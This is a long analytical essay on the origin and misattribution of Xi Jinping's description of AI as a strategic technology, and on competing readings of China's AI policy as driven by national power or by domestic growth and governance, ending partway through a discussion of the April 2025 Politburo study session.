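# Xi Jinping's description of AI as "a strategic technology leading the future"

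## What Xi said in October 2018 and where the phrase comes from

On 31 October 2018 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, gave a speech on artificial intelligence to the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials. English-language writing on AI policy tends to reduce the speech to his description of AI as "a strategic technology leading the future". In some accounts he also called it an important driver of great-power competition. Commentators often pair his words with Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI will be "ruler of the world", and conclude that China's leadership wants AI chiefly for strength against other states.

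Neither phrase appears in the published record of the speech. The words about "leading the future" come from a national AI plan that China's State Council, the cabinet, issued in July 2017. Fifteen months later, Xi made a similar but somewhat narrower claim, that AI leads "this round" of technological and industrial change. The closest he came to mentioning great-power competition was a line about competition in science and technology. These differences are small, but the misquoted version is often quoted alone as evidence of what China's leaders want from AI, while the full speech covered topics from self-reliance in core technology to elder care.

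Chinese officials routinely use the label "strategic technology" (战略性技术) for technologies they consider essential to national development. The term has no specifically military meaning.

### The session and its readout

Xi made the remark at a Politburo study session, a meeting of about two hours at which an expert lectures the leadership on one subject and Xi then speaks. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, traces the format to Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao, who introduced it soon after taking over the Party in 2002. Party officials choose the lecturer and work through the text with him, sometimes over three dress rehearsals, and one professor who lectured in 2013 said his session took more than three months to prepare. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who said the purposes of these meetings included sending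 signals to lower officials, building consensus at the top and polishing the leaders' image.

So a study session is more useful for finding the approved wording of existing policy than for finding new policy. Ministries reuse that wording. For example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its 2021 guidance on blockchain.

The lecturer in October 2018 was Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He also sat on the advisory committee the government formed that year to help carry out the 2017 AI plan. The South China Morning Post reported in *Develop and control* (2018) that Xi had never before gathered the Politburo to study AI.

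The state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary of such a meeting, called a readout, but there is no transcript. The Chinese readout of this session is fairly long, but official media gave much less detail in English, so DigiChina, a Stanford-based project on Chinese technology policy, translated the whole Chinese text a few days later.

A second Chinese text of the speech appears in *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a collection of Xi's statements on science and innovation from 2012 to 2023. A Party-education office in one city's science and technology system compiled the collection as study material. It has seven excerpts from the speech, five of which closely follow the readout and two of which include material that Xinhua left out.

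### The speech in order

Xinhua began with Xi's general argument that AI is an "important driving force" of a new round of scientific and industrial change. He said that developing it faster affects the "strategic issue" of whether China can seize the opportunities of that change.

The passage that people quote comes after the lecture. Xi called AI the strategic technology leading this round of change and said that it has a "lead goose" (头雁) effect, meaning that progress in AI pulls other fields along behind it. He said that AI was profoundly influencing the economy, social progress and "the structure of international politics and economics". He then argued for faster development of AI, calling it a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global science and technology competition and a "strategic resource" for a leap in Chinese science, for industrial upgrading and for productivity.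 In Party language, a handhold (抓手) is something practical that officials can use to advance a larger task.

Xi then turned to core technology, the most competitive part of the speech. He wanted scientists to enter the "no man's land" beyond the current frontier. He said China should be among the leaders in AI theory, take the lead in key technologies, and keep those technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He told officials to work on the country's weak points. He listed its strengths as vast quantities of data and a huge market, and asked for research that follows demand. Zhang Lifan, a commentator in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that the speech showed Xi's attachment to self-reliance, the policy of making key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers.

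That seems right, though Xi's language of high ground and front ranks is less specific to AI than it looks. In October 2019 he held a study session on blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. In the excerpts in the 2023 compilation, he makes much the same demands, calling for China to be at the forefront of theory, hold the commanding heights of innovation, and control its own core technology. Few people read the blockchain speech as a bid for world domination. The vocabulary shows that Xi thinks of new technologies as contests, but we need other evidence to tell how much more he thought was at stake in AI.

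The part on the economy is about as long as the part on core technology. Xi said China was moving from high-speed growth to "high-quality development" and urgently needed innovations like AI to make the change. He wanted AI to raise productivity across the economy and to spread through farming, manufacturing and services. He also hoped for growth in areas including low-carbon industry, modern supply chains and the sharing economy.

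Xi then turned to livelihoods, covering education, medicine, housing, transport, sport, domestic service, and help for disabled and elderly people. On government, he called for AI systems to support official decisions, better forecasting of what the public needs, smart cities, and "deep application" of AI in public security, which in China includes policing. In a few lines near the end, he said officials should study and prevent the potential dangers of AI, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep the technology "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also asked for research on legal and ethical problems and for new laws. He closed by telling officials at every level to learn about the science.

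Xi does not name a rival country or mention the armed forces anywhere in the readout. The second omission is a little surprising because the 2017 plan has a section on sharing AI research between the civilian and military sectors.

### "The future" and "this round"

The words "AI is a strategic technology leading the future" (人工智能是引领未来的战略性技术) appear in the plan's opening survey of the strategic situation. As far as the record shows, Xi did not speak them. The State Council (国务院, 2017) began the paragraph by calling AI a new focus of international competition. After the quoted words, it added that the major developed countries treat AI as a way to raise national competitiveness and protect national security, and it concluded that China must take the strategic initiative too. Quoting the phrase as a statement about competition between states therefore fits its original context, but attributing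 it to Xi appears to be wrong.

In Chinese, the sentences in the plan and in Xi's speech both use the verb 引领, to lead or guide, and end in "strategic technology". In the plan, AI leads the future as a whole, while in Xi's speech it leads "this round of scientific and technological revolution and industrial change". The similarity is harder to see in English translations. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the plan's wording as "will lead in the future", which makes the future the time when AI leads rather than what it leads. DigiChina's 2018 translation of Xi's speech uses "heralding" for the same verb.

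Xi had used the idea behind "this round" before. In November 2013 he reminded the Central Committee, the larger body from which the Politburo comes, that China had missed the industrial revolution under the Qing dynasty and another wave of technological change in the 1960s and 1970s, during the Cultural Revolution. A "round" in this sense is a chance that comes along every few generations and that a country can miss. When Xi said in 2018 that AI was at the front of the current round, he was talking about catching up as much as about getting ahead.

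It is unclear whether Xi ever used the 2017 wording about AI on another occasion. He has spoken about AI many times, including in a keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026. China Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he described an unprecedentedly vigorous period of innovation there. In the statements whose wording is easy to check, he refers to the "new round". In May 2019 he wrote to a conference on AI and education that AI was a driving force leading a new round of change. In April 2025, at the Politburo's next study session on AI, he again called it a strategic technology and tied it to the new round, according to the Chinese readout, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调* (2025).

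| Speaker and date | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, July 2017 | 引领未来的战略性技术 | a strategic technology leading the future |
| Xi, October 2018, in the 2023 compilation | 引领这一轮科技革命和产业变革的战略性技术 | the strategic technology leading this round of technological revolution and industrial change |
| Xi, May 2019, in the 2023 compilation | 引领新一轮科技革命和产业变革的重要驱动力 | an important driving force leading the new round of technological revolution and industrial change |
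| Xi, April 2025, in the session's readout | 引领新一轮科技革命和产业变革的战略性技术 | a strategic technology leading the new round of technological revolution and industrial change |

Xi himself used the words 引领未来 ("lead the future") twice in 2013, when he recited an official guideline for science policy that ends with them: "innovate independently, leap ahead in key areas, support development, lead the future." In that guideline, the phrase applies to all of Chinese science.

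It is also unknown who first attributed the plan's sentence to Xi's speech. The mistake would have been easy to make, because whoever drafted the speech clearly had the plan at hand. Xi lists the same forces driving AI (mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks, brain science) in the same order as the plan, and the same is true of his list of AI's new features, from deep learning to autonomous control. A writer who knew both texts could quote one and cite the other without noticing. The mistake does little harm to the general point that the Chinese state regards AI as strategic, since the State Council said so in Xi's time and Xi said something very similar. But it credits Xi with a sentence from the plan's paragraph on international competition.

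### "Great-power competition"

The source of the other phrase, about an important driver of great-power competition, is harder to identify because the Chinese term, 大国竞争, is not in the readout. The phrase seems to combine three things Xi did say: that AI is an "important driving force", that it affects the structure of international politics and economics, and that it offers a handhold in global science and technology competition. But Xi said that AI drives the technological revolution, and the competition he mentioned is over science and technology, which is much narrower than great-power competition as a whole.

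Some of this blending happened on the day of the speech, when the South China Morning Post reported Xi as saying that AI mattered for "global geopolitics" and used the phrase "race for tech future" in its headline.

A clearer example came from Gao Wen himself. On 24 February 2025 the Party newspaper, People's Daily, printed his article *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* under the heading of studying Xi's thought. In the English translation from the newsletter Sinocism, Gao first quotes Xi's 2018 sentence about "this round", accurately and in quotation marks. Three paragraphs later, he uses Xi's 2018 language to describe AI as a key driving force of the new round of change. In the same sentence he adds his own description of AI as "a strategic high ground in great power competition", which is not in quotation marks in the article.

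That August, the state broadcaster's website, 央视网, published *向新而行|人工智能的“头雁”效应* (2025), a commentary on the "lead goose" image. It similarly opens by quoting Xi's sentence correctly and ends with the writers' own words about China seizing the technological high ground in great-power competition.

Neither text can be the source of a misquotation that circulated before 2025, and there is no sign that either led to a later one. They do show that writers for official Chinese outlets readily move from Xi's words to great-power competition within a few lines. Gao is a better witness than most because he gave the lecture in 2018, but his article is evidence of how the Party press explained Xi's view more than six years later, when rivalry with the United States over AI was much sharper.

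### What the readout left out

The two extra excerpts, on pages 151 and 152 of the 2023 compilation, are both about danger. In the first, Xi calls AI a "double-edged sword", like other technologies, and says it may change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge international norms. Then he cites Stephen Hawking's claim that the rise of powerful AI could be the best thing for humanity, or the worst. Hawking had said this in a video talk to a technology conference in Beijing in April 2017, adding that "we do not yet know which". A Chinese science site published the text within days as *霍金最新演讲:让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* (霍金 [Hawking], 2017).

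In the second excerpt, Xi says that research in China on AI safety is still relatively weak and that policy and law lag behind. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, and he seems to mean both here, since he then mentions state secrets. He asks for a system to supervise and assess AI safety and a mechanism to monitor dangers and give early warning of them.

It is unclear how far these excerpts can be trusted. The compiling office says only that it belongs to "the municipal science and technology system", without naming the city. A copy is on the website of the Shanghai Institute of Ceramics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The compiler is a local Party body producing study material, several levels below the central publishers who issue Xi's collected works. It gives the date and occasion of the speech but cites no printed source for it, and no other official publication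 of the two passages has been found. Yang Xiujun (杨秀君, 2024), in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*, a survey of Xi's statements on AI in a leading Marxist journal, devotes a section to risk and ethics that quotes the 2018 speech from People's Daily but mentions neither the sword nor Hawking. Yang may not have had the longer text, or may have kept to what the central press had printed.

However, the excerpts fit the readout very well. The first ends on the formula "secure, reliable, and controllable" and the second on the call for legal and ethical research. These are the two things Xi says about risk in the readout, as would be expected if Xinhua's editors had cut two paragraphs down to a few lines. The list of dangers and the request for monitoring also follow the 2017 plan nearly word for word, as the undisputed parts of the speech do. This is weaker evidence, because the plan was public and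 a forger could have copied it. But a local study office had little reason to invent a Hawking quotation for the general secretary, and doing so would have been risky. The passages are probably genuine, but citations should name the compilation as the source.

If they are genuine, they change the history slightly. ChinaTalk's contributor found Xi's remarks on safety in April 2025 more forward-leaning than those of 2018, and cited his call for risk monitoring and early warning as more detailed than before. But Xi had apparently already asked the Politburo for an early-warning mechanism in 2018, so part of the difference is that Xinhua published more of his concerns in 2025.

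## The case that China sees AI chiefly as national power

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin held an "open lesson" for students in Yaroslavl. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) put the expected online audience at more than a million schoolchildren. Putin called AI the future "not only for Russia, but for all humankind", and said it came with "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict". He then said: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world."

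*Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017), published in Fortune, uses the English wording of Putin's statement from RT, the Russian state-funded broadcaster. The Kremlin's text of his opening remarks does not include the statement, so he presumably made it later in the event, and the quotation comes from press reports.

People who quote the sentence usually leave out Putin's other remarks. He also said that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", and he promised that if Russia led in AI, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology. The sentence was partly a warning, and Meyer noted that some outlets had wrongly presented it as a Russian plan to take over the world. But Putin did have war in mind, predicting that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose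 drones lost would have to surrender, according to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017).

### How the sentence became attached to China

American analysts took up Putin's sentence within weeks. In November 2017 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, the first long study of China's military plans for AI. In the preface, Paul Scharre, who ran the think tank's technology programme, lists an American AI plan from October 2016, then China's 2017 AI plan, then Putin's sentence. In the next paragraph he describes China as "poised to be a major player in this unfolding competition". Kania's introduction opens with a quotation from the Chinese plan and does not quote Putin. A later CNAS commentary, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition,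 and the Balance of Power* (2018), starts with Putin's words and treats them as a belief that was spreading around the world.

Writers have continued to link Putin's prediction to China's 2017 plan. On 1 November 2024 the Pacific Forum, a research institute, published Olugbade's *How China Plans to Rule the World in Artificial Intelligence*, which opens with Putin and, unusually, mentions that he was talking about the dangers of monopoly. Olugbade then says the prediction "seems to be true" of the United States and China, and lists nine ways in which China hopes to gain influence through AI, mostly taken from the plan. In The Week's *Will China win the race to become the AI superpower?*, a summary of a German newspaper column moves from Putin's prediction to the plan, which it credits to Xi personally.

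Writers who pair Putin's sentence with a Chinese text usually choose China's 2017 AI plan. No text found so far sets the sentence directly beside Xi's 2018 words. Scharre wrote before Xi's 2018 speech, and Olugbade does not quote it.

The pairing is a weak argument about China. Putin was predicting what AI would do to the world, which is no evidence of what anyone in Beijing believed. Other leaders were saying similar things. Ifri's *Artificial Intelligence, The New Chess Piece Of Geopolitics* compares Putin's sentence with one from François Hollande, then president of France, who had said a few months earlier that the nations that mastered AI would be "the powers of tomorrow". Putin also went on to discuss drone warfare, whereas the readout of Xi's speech does not mention military use.

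Scharre or Olugbade could fairly reply that they use Putin only to illustrate a view, and that their evidence comes from Chinese documents, which both texts discuss at length. But then the quotation is unnecessary, and there is some reason to drop it, because it adds the idea that one winner will rule everyone else. The State Council's stated goal was for China to become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, which is very ambitious but is about being first in a field.

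### The evidence from Chinese documents

The 2017 plan is the best single document supporting the view that China's leaders value AI chiefly for strength relative to other states. It opens with international competition and national security, and it discusses defence explicitly. The State Council wanted AI of all kinds to "become quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation". One of the plan's basic principles is that military and civilian researchers should share resources and pass technology to each other. A separate section calls for regular coordination between universities, research institutes, companies and the arms industry. Chinese officials call this policy military-civil fusion. Kania describes its aim as building up the armed forces and promoting economic growth at the same time. The passages therefore show that the government intended military use from the start,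 but not that it put military use first.

Gregory Allen made the most influential claim about Xi's own beliefs in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). He wrote that China's leaders, "including President Xi Jinping", think being at the forefront of AI is critical to global competition for military and economic power. Allen had visited China four times in the second half of 2018 and had met diplomats, heads of military AI laboratories, think-tank experts and company executives. But to support the claim about Xi, he cites the attention Xi had given the 2017 plan and quotes the plan's opening lines. He quotes the October 2018 speech to make a different point, that China wants both world leadership in AI and less dependence on foreign technology.

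Kania's evidence has a similar gap. She writes that the leadership treats AI as "a core aspect of national and military power", but the statement by Xi that she cites next is about AI and robotics in China's economic prospects. Kania and Allen may both be right about Xi. Allen probably learned a good deal in his conversations that he could not attribute by name, and he admits that any generalisation about such a large leadership oversimplifies. Still, readers who take the claim as a report of something Xi said are mistaken.

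Allen also reads one line of the plan more strongly than its wording supports. He says the plan identifies AI as a "historic opportunity" for leapfrogging in national security, meaning that China could skip a stage of military technology and gain an edge over the United States. But the sentence, given in his footnote, includes supporting national security as one aim and applies "leapfrog development" to the competitiveness of the nation as a whole. His report has better support for the military claim elsewhere. Zeng Yi, an executive at the arms maker Norinco, said in October 2018 that AI would bring "a leapfrog development" in military technology.

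Allen also records much Chinese worry about an arms race. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former vice foreign minister, called for countries to cooperate against the threat AI posed to mankind. One official told Allen that AI might make states more willing to attack, because they would risk fewer casualties of their own. A scholar at a military think tank privately favoured something like arms control, though he thought it would be very hard to monitor. In September 2018 a government think tank published a white paper urging China to avoid AI arms races.

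Allen did not think these worries had slowed the military work. On 24 October 2018, a week before the Politburo session, Major General Ding Xiangrong told a defence forum in Beijing that China should use intelligent technology to narrow the gap with the most advanced militaries. That April, China had told the United Nations that it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would prohibit nothing useful. He did not conclude that the officials were insincere, because governments have often deplored arms races while taking part in them.

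### Xi's own words

On the day of the 2018 session, Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, wrote in *Politburo signals more support for economy* (Bishop, 2018) that the Party clearly saw AI as "the primary future technology battleground", whose winner would have "massive economic, social and military advantages". The first half of his account, about commanding heights and self-reliance, follows the speech closely. The military advantages are not in the readout, but they are a reasonable guess about what the Politburo had in mind, from someone who reads Party documents for a living.

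Xi had been more direct about technology in general. The US House Foreign Affairs Committee's *General Secretary Xi in His Own Words* (2020) quotes him telling the Chinese Academy of Sciences in July 2013 that advanced science and technology is "a national weapon in modern times". In March that year, he had said that only a country that controls its own core technology can guarantee its economic and defence security.

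"Weapon" may be too strong a translation. New America's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* notes that a similar term in a 2018 speech by Xi, which it translates as "important instruments" of the state, means both a tool and a weapon. It interprets computer chips and operating systems as instruments of national power, whether the state uses them for security abroad, stability at home or economic leadership. This supports the national-power reading only if power includes a strong economy and control at home.

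A more recent remark by Xi is also often applied to AI. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) calls the struggle between America and China over AI and innovation the defining geopolitical contest of the century, and says that Xi has framed it as the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". The quotation comes from his June 2024 address to a national science and technology conference, where he urged scientists to make up for China's weakness in original research and complained of foreign control over key technologies. His wording is much closer to the language of great-power rivalry than anything in the 2018 readout, though he was speaking about science and technology as a whole.

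Xi has also spoken specifically about military AI when discussing the armed forces. In his report to the Party congress in October 2017, a year before the study session, he called for faster development of "military intelligentization". At the next congress, in October 2022, he asked the army to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" (quoted in Stokes 2024, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*). These lines are better evidence than the 2018 speech that Xi wants AI for military strength. They also make the absence of that aim from the published readout of the 2018 speech less significant, because he evidently held it already and the speech was about science and the economy. But each is one line in a report on all of the Party's work, so they don't show how he ranks military strength against his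 other reasons for wanting AI.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese strategists describe "intelligentization" (智能化), the word in Xi's 2017 report, as the third stage of an army's development. In the first stage, mechanization, an army acquires modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. In the second, informatization, it links them through networks such as satellite navigation. In the third, it adds AI and related technologies to the whole force.

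AI matters so much in this theory because Chinese strategists expect future wars to be contests between systems. American forces are powerful partly because satellites, data links and supply networks connect them, so an enemy that cuts those connections may be able to defeat them without destroying every ship. Finding the weak points during a battle requires sorting through far more information than human staff could handle in time. Stokes, who testified to a US congressional commission in February 2024, described AI as critical to the strategy for this reason. According to Kania, some Chinese military thinkers go further and expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions.

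These ideas moved into official policy fairly quickly. When Kania wrote in 2017, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) did not seem to have a formal AI strategy, and its thinking drew heavily on American programmes. Its officers feared a "generational gap" with the US military. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". In 2020 the leadership set a goal for 2027 of speeding up all three stages together, rather than one after another.

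Stokes cites a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that examined 343 PLA equipment contracts and found AI purchases in seven areas, including autonomous vehicles, intelligence, logistics, command and target recognition. Yet he found little public information about specific AI systems in service, and judged that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared at the time to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. He thought American export controls, a shortage of skilled staff and its own bureaucracy could hold the PLA back.

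Williams reported in mid-2025 that Norinco had demonstrated AI for command and control, intelligence collection and drone swarms, and he expects the PLA to be a "primary beneficiary" of China's push in AI. He also cites a 2023 study by RAND, an American research organisation, of Chinese military and Party writings from 2017 to 2022. It found enthusiasm mixed with insecurity about how far China was behind the United States. Fortune reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had accused Alibaba and Baidu, both major AI developers, of supporting the Chinese military. The accusation comes from a rival government, but military-civil fusion was meant to produce close ties between AI companies and the armed forces.

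Because of secrecy, this evidence may overstate or understate China's progress in military AI. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his later testimony to the same commission, Allen warned that Chinese military journals often print personal opinion and speculation and may exaggerate the army's strength. He said the systems themselves generally stay secret until they are advanced enough to deter an enemy or ready for export. Allen, who had by then served at the Pentagon's AI centre, also reported that the PLA had twice refused to put the risks of military AI on the agenda for talks. In 2018 the Norinco executive Zeng told a conference that future battlefields would have "no people fighting". The published transcript left out his whole presentation, but Allen had been in the room and had written down the interpreters' version.

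### Growth as a source of power

So far this is a strong case that China wants military AI, as every large military power does. To show that China puts national power first, proponents of this view need to explain why so much of its AI policy is about factories, hospitals and productivity.

Allen gives the best explanation in his 2019 CNAS report, where he compares China with the Soviet Union. Well into the 1980s, the Soviet government gave priority to military uses of the chip-making equipment it had illegally imported, and its chip industry never became competitive. China has mostly used foreign technology to build commercial industries. Allen argues that this is itself a security policy, because China's leaders have concluded that competitive companies will do more for national security in the long run than quick military use of stolen technology. Successful companies make China less vulnerable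 to American pressure, and they pay for talent and research that the army can later use. On this view, the economic passages in the plan and in Xi's speech are part of the national-power case.

There is some evidence that Xi sees AI chiefly as national power. In March 2013 he said that "a big economy doesn't mean a powerful economy", and that countries fall persistently behind because their technology falls behind. Trivium China's *It's the technology, stupid* (2023), an analysis of a Party collection of his remarks, concludes that he will tolerate a weaker economy as long as China becomes more innovative. If that is right, growth is not his main reason for wanting advanced technology.

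Allen's argument is hard to test, because if a missile programme and a hospital programme both count as evidence that China wants power, no Chinese AI policy could count against it. Trivium predicts that Xi will give up some growth for technological strength when he cannot have both. This claim is more useful because it could turn out to be false. But the remarks it is based on are about technology in general and do not show that Xi has made that choice over AI.

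## The case that growth and government at home come first

China's 2017 AI plan is the document that best supports the national-power reading, but it also supports the main alternative, the development reading. On that reading, China's leaders value AI chiefly for growth, industrial upgrading and governing at home.

The State Council followed the plan's paragraph on international competition with one on the economy and one on society. In DigiChina's translation, it called AI a "new engine of economic development". China's economy had entered a "new normal", the official term for slower growth, and the State Council admitted that restructuring was "very arduous". The paragraph on society began with an ageing population and a damaged environment. The State Council expected AI to improve schools, hospitals, pensions and courts. It also wanted AI to detect shifts in what groups of people were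 thinking and feeling, and said the technology had an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable.

The only figures in the plan's list of objectives are for the size of the AI industry.

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

One of the plan's four basic principles is that the market should lead. Companies would choose technical routes and take the main role in setting product standards. The government kept a large role, covering planning, policy support, security, regulation and ethical rules. Even so, the principle makes more sense for an industry that has to find customers than for a weapons programme.

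The plan's tasks have a similar balance, with one paragraph on cooperation between civilian and military researchers and four subsections each on the economy and society. Length is a weak guide to priority here, though. The State Council runs the civilian government and does not command the army, and it would be very unlikely to publish the army's plans even if it had them.

### Jeffrey Ding's argument

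In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (March 2018), Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called economic benefit the "primary, immediate driving force" behind China's development of AI. He pointed to China's unfavourable demographics and its need to meet growth targets. The consultancy PwC had estimated that AI could raise China's GDP by as much as 26%, and that no other country had more to gain. The McKinsey Global Institute thought machines could take over 51% of work activities in China, the highest share of any country.

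The industry targets measure gross output, which is everything an industry sells to final users and to other industries. He also calculated that the 2020 target required China's AI industry to grow tenfold in three years, assuming that the State Council started from a figure similar to one market research firm's forecast of about 15 billion yuan for 2017.

This evidence shows that China had a great deal to gain economically, but not that the prospect of gain moved the leadership more than rivalry did. Ding also reported signs of rivalry. Two professors who had advised on the plan described the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over a champion at Go, a game invented in China, as a "Sputnik moment". Ding thought it reasonable to suppose that China saw AI strategy partly as a contest with the United States.

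He was more persuasive about the people carrying out the policy. Fifteen government offices shared the work, ministries were already fighting over who was in charge, and some local governments had started before Beijing did. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council issued its plan. City officials who set up a fund like that presumably want investment and jobs, whatever Xi's own aims for AI are.

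Ding's later work on how technology makes countries powerful makes his 2018 line harder to use against the national-power reading. In testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said that using new technology to outgrow rivals had been central to the rise and fall of great powers. AI, like electricity, is useful in almost every industry but raises productivity only after many of them have adopted it. Ding therefore thinks diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, matters more than who invents it. In an interview, South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he gave the example of the Soviet Union, which was a leader in electrical innovation but fell behind the United States in putting electricity to use. He also said that long-run growth is central to a country's "geopolitical and military influence".

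Ding does not think Chinese leaders have fully absorbed this. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he criticised leaders in both countries for their obsession with being first to invent things. He cited remarks from 2018 in which Xi went through the technologies behind each industrial revolution, and a later commentary in a Party publication on how Britain, and then the United States, took the lead in productivity. On Ding's account, Chinese leaders want growth and also connect it with which country leads. The words "primary, immediate" in Ding's 2018 report allow for that second concern.

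### Looser and tighter rules

The government's treatment of Chinese technology companies is better evidence than its plans, because it was sometimes very costly. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control over AI when they feel confident about the technology and the economy, and loosen it when they feel weak.

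Until early 2020, Chinese technology companies had plenty of funding and faced few rules. China's share of global investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. By the end of the period, Chinese companies dominated the market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had roughly caught up with the United States. The government then cracked down on the industry. It stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. The internet regulator told companies that their recommendation algorithms must promote "positive energy". With growth at 8.4% in 2021, the leadership seemed to think the economy could withstand the crackdown.

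OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that China was behind in AI. China's economy grew only 3.1% that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, an impossible requirement. Scholars objected publicly, and companies including Baidu lobbied privately against the rules. The final version, published in July, was softer but still burdensome. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, gained influence over AI policy, and the regulator lost some.

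The crackdown is hard to reconcile with the national-power reading, because a government that wanted AI chiefly to beat the United States would have been unwise to attack some of the companies most able to do it. But Singer and Sheehan's explanation is also partly about the United States. They say the leadership felt free to act because it thought China had caught up, and relented after an American company showed otherwise. Since the economy and China's technological position rose and fell together, we can't tell from the episode which mattered more.

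In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones while China's economy was still weak. Singer and Sheehan found signs that the government was both tightening control over AI and promoting it. The government ordered companies to label AI-generated content, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. At the same time, officials were urging everyone to use AI.

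### AI Plus

That campaign is AI Plus, China's programme for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. China's premier first proposed it in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024, according to Ren's *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (2025). In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan still considered it "more like a policy meme" than a policy, because it gave no ministry anything specific to do. Local officials had set their own targets instead, such as a 100-billion-yuan AI industry in Liaoning province by 2027.

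That August, the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set national targets and laid out a decade of work to bring AI into nearly every industry and part of society. Its six priority areas are science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) lists the main targets. New smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) should reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

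Those targets look very ambitious beside a Microsoft estimate from November 2025, cited in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. But the estimate counts people while the targets cover devices and software, so the gap between the targets and current use may be smaller than it seems.

The AI Plus programme kept growing in 2026. The five-year plan for 2026–30 calls for its full implementation. The industry ministry wants more than 20,000 large software companies to have AI development platforms by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews's *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). On 3 November, officials from the economic planning agency said they would deepen AI Plus to encourage new sources of growth, according to China Daily's *Use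 of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

Xi's vocabulary also appears in discussion of AI Plus. People's Daily's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) quotes Zhu Songchun, who runs an AI institute in Beijing and belongs to a national political advisory body. Zhu described AI as "a strategic technology leading a new round of technological revolution", almost exactly Xi's wording, and went on to talk about AI spreading through the economy and society. Here the phrase introduces a discussion of how industries use AI, whereas English-language commentators quote it as a sign of geopolitical ambition.

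AI Plus is probably the best evidence for the development reading, but China might also be concentrating on adoption because it has a better chance of winning there. It is short of advanced chips, and its companies have much less to spend than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

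### The April 2025 study session

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. The headline of Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025, in English translation), includes both self-reliance and a strong orientation towards applications.

Xi told the Politburo that to "win superiority in the field of AI" China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He asked for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, so that China would control its own AI systems from the hardware up. He listed China's advantages, including plentiful data, a complete industrial system and a large market, and said companies should lead innovation. He said tax policy, government purchasing and AI lessons at every stage of education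 would help. He ended with international cooperation and aid to developing countries.

DigiChina asked a group of specialists what they made of it and published their answers as Webster and Loke's *Forum*. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China's leaders expected to win their competition with the United States through AI adoption and had little interest in racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. She connected this with a principle Xi introduced in 2020, which she understood to mean that economic value should guide research priorities. The government's choices after ChatGPT also fitted this view, because it widened access to data and computing power instead of giving key resources to a few favoured AGI companies.

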